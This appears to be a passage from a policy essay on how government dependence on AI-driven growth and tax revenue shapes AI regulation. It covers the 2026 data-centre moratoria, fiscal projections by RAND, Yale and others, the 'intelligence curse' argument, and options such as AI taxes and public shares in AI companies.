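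Voters also feel the harm from data centres sooner, because they pay higher electricity bills every month, whereas a catastrophe caused by an advanced model is uncertain and may be years away. This could explain why states restrict data centre construction even though it brings in money, while most safety laws require little more than paperwork.

Party loyalty explains only part of the pattern. Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican candidate for governor of Ohio, also urged a temporary halt to approvals, and Mike Rogers, a Republican running for the Senate in Michigan, supported a one-year moratorium. In these elections, at least, opposing data centres proved the better strategy, although Sacks had argued in May that growth was more popular than AI was unpopular.

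Two bills in Congress, described in Heffernan's hostile but detailed *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (2026), would cost much more. The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act would stop anyone from building or upgrading a large AI data centre until Congress passed laws on safety, workers, electricity prices and the environment. If replacing old servers counted as upgrading, the tax base of a place like Loudoun County would shrink every year. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would freeze the training and modification of any system that had used at least 10^25 operations in training, a level leading models passed around 2023. The freeze would last until a new federal department had written safety rules.

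| Measure | Status in November 2026 | What it would restrain | Likely cost to public revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | In force | Secrecy about safety plans and incidents | Very small |
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in 2024 | Release of models that pose an unreasonable risk | Small, unless it delayed a major model |
| Pause on approvals, Texas | Governor-elect promises to continue it | New data centres | Lost growth in property tax |
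| Data Center Moratorium Act, federal | Before Congress | Building and upgrading of large AI data centres | Large, mostly through share prices and property tax |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, federal | Before Congress, without a hearing | Training and modification of advanced models | Possibly large, through share prices |

The federal bills had 20 and 12 supporters in a House of 435 members, according to Heffernan. Such low support is consistent with government dependence on the industry, which would make expensive restraints hard to pass. But sweeping bills usually fail, even when they would cost the government nothing, and both of these came from the left wing of what was then the minority party.

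### Policy after the market fell

Share prices fell on 5 November, two days after the elections and before any new restriction had taken effect. IBTimes UK's *Tech Stocks Just Crashed by $2.3 Trillion* (2026) points out that investors were reacting to the possibility of one. If politicians feared for share prices, those who had promised restrictions now had a strong reason to soften them.

Senator Bernie Sanders demanded a national data-centre moratorium on the day of the fall. Leading Democrats continued to prepare bills that would require independent safety tests before companies release advanced models and make developers liable for harm, according to Business Today's *Tough regulations ahead?*. Chuck Schumer, who expected to lead the new Senate majority, said he would protect consumers from the energy costs of data centres.

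Trump responded to the fall in share prices by telling voters that the market had crashed because Democrats had won, and that "you only have yourselves to blame" (Rahman, 2026, *How much big tech firms that signed Trump AI deal lost*). He also said he would work with states that "want to become RICH". He had not made these economic arguments in his replies in September. They show that he saw political value in share prices, but a president whose party has just lost Congress would probably blame the winning party for a crash in any industry.

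But Trump's position on regulation moved the other way. According to ACS's *Tech shares hammered as US voters reject data centres*, he now said that he "doesn't mind guardrails" and would work with Democrats on safeguards. In September he had similarly signed a voluntary accord with the heads of several AI companies, about two weeks after dismissing their warnings as a hoax, and chip shares had fallen in between. In both cases the market fell and he became slightly more open to restraint, which is the opposite of what the wealth channel predicts. Public alarm in September and a lost election in November are more likely causes.

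The autumn is still an early test, because the new Congress and most new governors take office in January, and it is easier to promise a policy than to vote for it. China's leaders let technology shares fall for more than a year before they softened their policy. KJZZ's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) notes that ordinary Americans also own AI shares through their retirement accounts. A longer fall could therefore change voters' minds before their representatives change theirs.

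### Other explanations for resistance to AI regulation

Trump and Johnson most often gave rivalry with China as their reason, and fear of falling behind is a plausible motive. But the administration has also let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China in return for a payment to the Treasury. Officials have defended such sales as a way to keep Chinese companies reliant on American technology. Even so, a government concerned only with keeping its lead would probably have blocked them.

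Lobbying has been heavy. In 2025 investors and technology executives set up a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. ACS puts Musk's spending on the 2026 campaign at about US$400 million. But in September the heads of three leading AI companies asked for a slower pace, and Trump and Johnson turned them down, so ordinary lobbying by those companies cannot explain the refusal. Chip makers and investors had different interests, and sceptics suspected the three leaders of wanting rules that would keep out new competitors.

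Opposition to regulation on principle fits the timing best, because Trump scrapped Biden's safety policy before most of the striking estimates of AI's share of growth appeared. The growth argument may have reinforced a position the administration already held. But AI share prices had been rising since late 2022, so officials may have had gains in stock-market wealth in mind from the start.

Officials may also sincerely doubt the hazard. Trump calls it a hoax, and someone who believes that has no reason to give up anything to prevent it. Johnson and Vance, by contrast, both acknowledge that AI carries risks. Doubt can also come from dependence on an industry, as it may have among British ministers who delayed action on smoking in the 1950s. The columnist Brian Beutler, quoted by The Week, accuses Trump of ignoring the warnings to prop up the economy in the short term, but offers no statement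 or document to support this.

Officials' reactions to a proposed joint slowdown with China would help show whether rivalry or growth motivates them. A joint slowdown could preserve the American lead while still reducing investment and share prices. Officials worried only about China should therefore accept it if they could verify China's compliance, while those protecting growth should still refuse. Johnson's reply in September was consistent with either motive. He expected Trump and Xi Jinping to "make commitments to one another" on AI, but rejected the idea of an international agency to regulate it.

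## Projections of how AI could change what governments live on

Governments in most rich countries get most of their tax revenue from people's work. If AI took over much of that work, tax revenue could fall even as output grew. Governments that depend on taxing wages would then have a financial reason to slow job losses, tax AI companies, or both. Nobody has observed this yet. The estimates depend on assumptions about how jobs, prices and growth would change, and the predictions about how governments would respond are arguments, many of them based on analogies with oil.

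### Why growth may bring in little revenue

RAND, an American research organisation, attributes about two-thirds of US federal revenue to taxes on labour. Its earlier working paper, *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (2025), put the share at 84%, but that figure matches the share from all individual income and payroll taxes, including those on dividends and capital gains. In 1950, businesses and individuals each paid roughly half of federal taxes.

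The US federal government taxes income from capital more lightly than wages. The top income tax rate on wages is 37%, compared with 21% on corporate profits and 23.8% on long-term capital gains, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). Much capital is also held in retirement accounts and charitable endowments, which have tax advantages.

Suppose an economy produces $100 billion, of which workers receive $60 billion and owners of capital $40 billion. A government that taxes wages at 25% and capital income at 15% collects $21 billion. If AI raises output to $110 billion and workers and owners each receive half, the government collects $22 billion, so revenue grows by less than 5% while output grows by 10%. At that level of output, revenue would fall below $21 billion only if workers' share of income fell below about 41%.

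ITIF, an American technology think tank, built a simple model to find that threshold for the United States (ITIF 2026). ITIF considers a lasting collapse in labour income highly unlikely, because workers displaced by earlier technologies moved into new occupations, so it advises governments not to redesign their taxes around one.

### What the models project

RAND's projections depend on whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether a few AI companies can charge monopoly prices. RAND simulated a 10% shock to employment under each combination of these conditions.

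| | Displaced workers find new jobs | Displaced workers find no new jobs |
|---|---|---|
| A few companies charge monopoly prices for AI | Business taxes rise by 0.8% of GDP and labour taxes hold up | Business taxes rise by 0.2% of GDP and labour taxes fall by 1.5% |
| Competition keeps AI cheap | Labour taxes recover, but lower profits and prices reduce revenue | Labour taxes fall, and so do taxes on profits |

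Across the four scenarios, the change in federal revenue ranges from a gain of 1.0% of GDP to a loss of 1.6%. Cheap AI could hurt the budget because falling prices would shrink tax receipts in dollars but not the national debt. RAND also expects AI to displace highly paid workers first. The top tenth of earners pay 76% of federal individual income tax, so losing a small number of their jobs would reduce revenue a lot.

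The Budget Lab at Yale University had a more favourable projection, in which rapid AI growth would raise federal revenue by $216 billion in 2030, Axios reported. That scenario assumes that the economy grows by 3.3% a year and that labour's share of income falls. The gain would be twice as large if income did not shift towards capital, according to Pinner (2026). Even that doubled gain would cover only about a fifth of the $2.2 trillion deficit that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects in 2030. If AI raised growth only slowly, revenue would hardly change.

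*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) estimates how AI could affect US federal debt over 30 years. The CBO projects that the debt will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% over that period. If AI added half a percentage point a year to productivity growth in most of the private sector and everyone's income rose in proportion, debt would reach about 136% instead. With the same productivity growth, it would reach 126% if all the extra income went to the richest fifth of households, who pay higher tax rates.

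Their most extreme scenario doubles the boost to productivity, but many people permanently lose their jobs and all the extra income goes to wealthy owners of capital. Debt still reaches 126% of GDP, because the researchers assume that the government collects only 15% of that income, compared with the 25.9% that the richest fifth pay on average. At 25.9%, debt would fall to 81% of GDP, below its present level.

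Most of the improvement in these scenarios comes from spending. When everyone's income rises in proportion, debt ends up lower by 39% of GDP, and 30 points of that arise because non-interest spending grows more slowly than the economy. Higher revenue relative to GDP accounts for only two points. Dynan and colleagues warn that the improvement may be partly illusory, since Congress has tended to let much of this spending keep pace with the economy. Harvard economist Kenneth Rogoff similarly asks in the Hungarian business publication Portfolio what would stop governments from spending any extra revenue.

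The Economist, in an article republished by Hindustan Times, calculated what would happen to tax revenue if labour's share of national income fell by ten percentage points. Italy's deficit could more than double relative to GDP, and France and Germany could be affected almost as much. The United States would lose less, and Australia and South Korea, which tax capital relatively heavily, would be almost unaffected. Italy would lose about $90 billion a year in tax, and replacing displaced workers' earnings would cost it another $200 billion.

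| Projection | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | 10% shock to employment | US federal revenue changes by between +1.0% and -1.6% of GDP |
| Yale Budget Lab, in Axios | 3.3% annual growth and a falling labour share | $216 billion more US federal revenue in 2030 |
| Dynan and colleagues | Productivity grows 0.5 or 1 point a year faster | US debt is lower by 39% to 49% of GDP after 30 years |
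| The Economist, in Hindustan Times | Labour's share falls by ten points | Italy's deficit more than doubles relative to GDP |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Yale measures revenue in dollars, so growth can raise it even if the government collects a smaller share of output. RAND and The Economist measure losses relative to GDP, and a government can do worse by that measure while having more money to spend. Dynan and colleagues also assume that longer hours, better skills or new equipment make up for the lost workers, which keeps output growing even in their scenarios with heavy job losses. RAND's worst cases result from assuming that displaced workers find no other work. That assumption probably matters most, and it is the hardest to check in advance.

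Changes in spending could affect the results as much as changes in revenue. In a model described by Brookings, an exceptional rise in productivity could cut annual US deficits from about 6% of GDP to 2%, but an AI boom might achieve less. One reason is that better medicine would let more people live long enough to draw pensions. Philip Morris's consultants once credited smoking with the opposite effect, saving governments money. Support for displaced workers would also reduce the gain, according to another Yale study reported by Fortune (2026).

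### A treasury's reason to slow job losses

In the rule for when a government restrains an industry, R is the revenue the government would lose by doing so. If AI reduces revenue from taxes on wages by more than it increases revenue from taxes on profits, R becomes negative and restraint improves the budget. In RAND's scenario with monopoly prices and no new jobs, combined revenue from labour and business taxes falls by 1.3% of GDP. A measure that prevented half the job losses and halved both tax changes would save the US government more than $200 billion a year.

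The government might still refuse to slow AI adoption, because doing so would also reduce growth and share prices. Italy would have a stronger reason to act than the United States, since it relies heavily on taxing work and has few large AI companies to lose. But Italy could restrict AI use only within its own borders, and its businesses might then lose customers to foreign rivals that automated.

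A treasury that wants to protect wages could also favor the wrong restrictions on AI. A rule against replacing clerks with software would preserve payroll tax but do little to stop someone from using an advanced model to build a weapon. A safety test might prevent the weapon without saving any jobs, so the treasury would gain no revenue from it.

Current US tax law mostly favours automation. Employers owe 7.65 cents in payroll tax on each dollar of most wages and nothing comparable on software, and they can deduct equipment faster than it wears out. Douglas Elmendorf, a former director of the CBO, told The Center Square that he had seen no sign of Congress dealing with AI's effects on taxes and spending. There is little evidence so far that fear of losing wage taxes is influencing American policy.

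### The intelligence curse

In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply rentier-state theory to a future in which AI can do almost any job more cheaply than a person and governments have lost their taxes on wages. They argue that governments now provide schools, roads and fair courts partly because productive citizens pay more tax. In their view, once AI does the work, government revenue would come from AI companies and education would no longer earn the state a return.

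Citizens would also lose bargaining power, because neither employers nor the government would need their labour. Drago and Laine expect governments to cut spending on people and put the money into AI and the infrastructure it needs. A country that taxed its AI companies to support everyone else might fall behind its rivals. They suggest watching the make-up of public revenue for signs of this shift. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied an average of 11.5% of revenue in the countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. A rise towards the share that petrostates get from oil would be a warning sign.

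*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, makes the related argument that economies, governments and culture serve people partly because they need people to function. As AI replaces workers, officials and eventually soldiers, each replacement may look sensible, but together they remove the pressure that kept institutions responsive. Changes in one area can reinforce those in another, as when companies use their wealth to shape the rules. This could happen without anyone seizing power or any AI system rebelling. The argument relies less on tax than Drago and Laine's, so it could hold even if AI produced little public revenue.

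The intelligence curse argument is weakest where it assumes that states will collect large sums from AI. Unlike an oil field, an AI company can move its profits out of the country and, over time, its computers. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* warns that concentrated profits and weak tax coordination would threaten the revenue of most countries. A country that lost jobs to foreign AI companies it could not tax would have less revenue overall. It would be a poor state rather than a rentier state, because it would still need whatever its citizens could pay.

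Competition could also eliminate the profits. If several companies sell equally good models, or one gives its model away, customers benefit from lower prices and the government has to tax their spending to get a share. Brookings raises the possibility that even a successful company might report little taxable profit if it kept reinvesting its surplus. Because AI profits can run out, a government that depends on them has much the same reason to diversify as a petrostate. Drago and Laine argue instead that states will have less reason to develop other income, because AI itself will not run out as oil does.

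A government also might not neglect people it did not need to tax. Drago and Laine themselves cite research by Eibl and Hertog comparing Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea's infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt buy support with public services.

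Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect people from the effects of AI, because rulers could return to repression later, and AI surveillance and cheap drones could make revolt hopeless. This is a serious objection for autocracies, and it doesn't depend on the comparison with oil. In democracies, however, people can use their votes to demand public money. Governments already spend heavily on pensioners, who no longer do paid work. Pensioners are an imperfect comparison, though. Dynan and colleagues point out that many Americans regard Social Security and Medicare as benefits that people earned by working, so people who had never had a job might get less sympathy.

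Norway had a stable democracy before it found oil and kept it afterwards. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with relatively strong democracies did not. The oil research therefore gives more reason to worry about countries with weak institutions. But it covers governments that still needed people to run their offices and armies, so it may understate the danger from AI that could replace those people as well.

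In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) describe two opposite dangers. Advanced AI could give a state despotic powers of surveillance and control, or it could strengthen companies and other groups so much that the state loses its authority. In the second case, the government might be unable to collect any of AI's profits. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a published reply to Drago and Laine, agrees with their warning and proposes citizens' assemblies, with members chosen by lot, to give people a say that does not depend on their economic value. A country would probably have to establish these assemblies while its citizens still had the power to demand them.

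If the whole argument held, a state that relied on AI for its revenue would lose a great deal of money by restraining it, and the people harmed could do little to demand restraint. But a state that still relies on taxing wages has a financial interest in restraint. The outcome Drago and Laine describe therefore requires governments to let their existing tax base disappear first, whether because they fear rival countries, fail to see the loss coming or expect AI profits to replace it.

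### Taxes on AI

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) sets out the best-developed plan for replacing taxes on work. The Economist reports that Korinek works at Anthropic, though the paper lists his university and research posts. In the first of the plan's two stages, while people still do most of the consuming, governments would rely mainly on taxing what people buy. This could include a tax on consumers' use of tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. Businesses would be exempt so that the tax did not discourage production.

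In the second stage, AI systems own much of the economy's capital and use its output for their own purposes, so a tax on human consumption misses most of the value. Korinek and Lockwood compare the government's task to harvesting a growing tree. If it takes too much now, there will be less later. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax rate on the AI systems' capital is:

τ = 1 − β

Here β is how much people value a benefit next year compared with the same benefit now. If a benefit next year is worth 96% as much, the tax rate is 4%. The rate rises to about 11% if AI capital grows quickly and people are assumed to spread consumption over time differently. The formula assumes that the government can still tax AI systems that own most of the economy, the power Drago and Laine fear people will lose.

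Korinek and Lockwood deliberately leave out taxes meant to reduce AI's harms. They object to an early tax on computing power because it would discourage investment in AI, but a government that wanted slower development might adopt it for that reason. *What Federal Tax Policy Can Do About AI* (2026), by the American tax policy institute ITEP, lists taxes on specific harms from AI among Congress's options, along with higher taxes on wealthy investors and large corporations.

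A tax on AI alone would currently replace little of the tax on work. The Economist estimates, according to Hindustan Times, that Americans spend about $700 billion a year on building and running AI models, compared with $16 trillion on wages. A 10% tax on that AI spending would raise at most $70 billion, as much as an extra 0.44% tax on wages. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* warns that such a tax could create a "fiscal illusion" that Congress had solved the debt problem. It recommends taxing capital income more effectively instead.

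If the AI tax became a major source of revenue, it would give the treasury the same reason to oppose a ban as a cigarette excise does. Spending the revenue on permanent benefits would strengthen that reason. A yearly payment of $15,000 to every American would cost more than $5 trillion, according to Dynan and colleagues, and a government that relied on AI companies for even a tenth of that would have trouble restraining them. A government that spent the revenue on safety inspectors or temporary retraining could afford to lose it once the industry shrank.

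Broader taxes create less dependence on AI, but some still increase it. RAND estimates that taxing long-term capital gains like wages would raise $100 billion or more a year. The revenue would come from many industries, but it would leave the federal budget more sensitive to share prices, as California's already is. RAND also suggests replacing employers' payroll tax with a higher corporate tax. This would remove a penalty on hiring but require roughly doubling the effective tax rate on business income. If a restraint on AI then reduced the industry's profits, the Treasury would lose about twice as much corporate tax revenue as it would today.

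### Public shares in AI

A government could also own part of the industry through a sovereign wealth fund. Korinek and Lockwood see this as insurance, because the shares would gain most if AI transformed the economy and revenue from taxes on work collapsed. Dynan and colleagues add that companies have more ways to avoid tax than to avoid paying their shareholders, and that a later Congress would find it harder to give up the shares than to cut a tax rate.

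A fund that holds enough AI shares to protect a country well against AI's success will also lose heavily when the government restrains AI. Suppose one $500 billion government fund holds only AI companies, while another of the same size holds 15% in AI companies and the rest in shares whose prices do not change. If AI shares triple in value while workers lose their jobs, the first fund gains $1 trillion and the second gains $150 billion. If a safety rule instead lowers AI share prices by 20%, the first fund loses $100 billion and the second loses $15 billion.

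A fund with a withdrawal limit like Norway's could replace tax revenue lost while AI development was restrained, but a government that spent the dividends as they arrived would come to depend on them. Dynan and colleagues also distinguish active from passive ownership. An active owner could vote for slower development, though officials might also use the votes to favour their friends. A passive owner would have a financial stake in AI without that influence.

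Governments could instead give the shares to citizens, an idea called Universal Basic Capital. Citizens would then have some income and economic power that did not depend on a job, which partly addresses Drago and Laine's concern. But millions of voters would also have a personal reason to dislike rules that lowered AI share prices. Giving citizens shares in a broad index fund would weaken that reason, but would pay them less if AI companies captured most of the economy's gains.

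One proposal, the windfall clause, would have AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any exceptionally large profit. A government would have trouble budgeting around money that might never arrive, so the promise would create little dependence at first. It would also provide no money to pay for restraint before the windfall comes.
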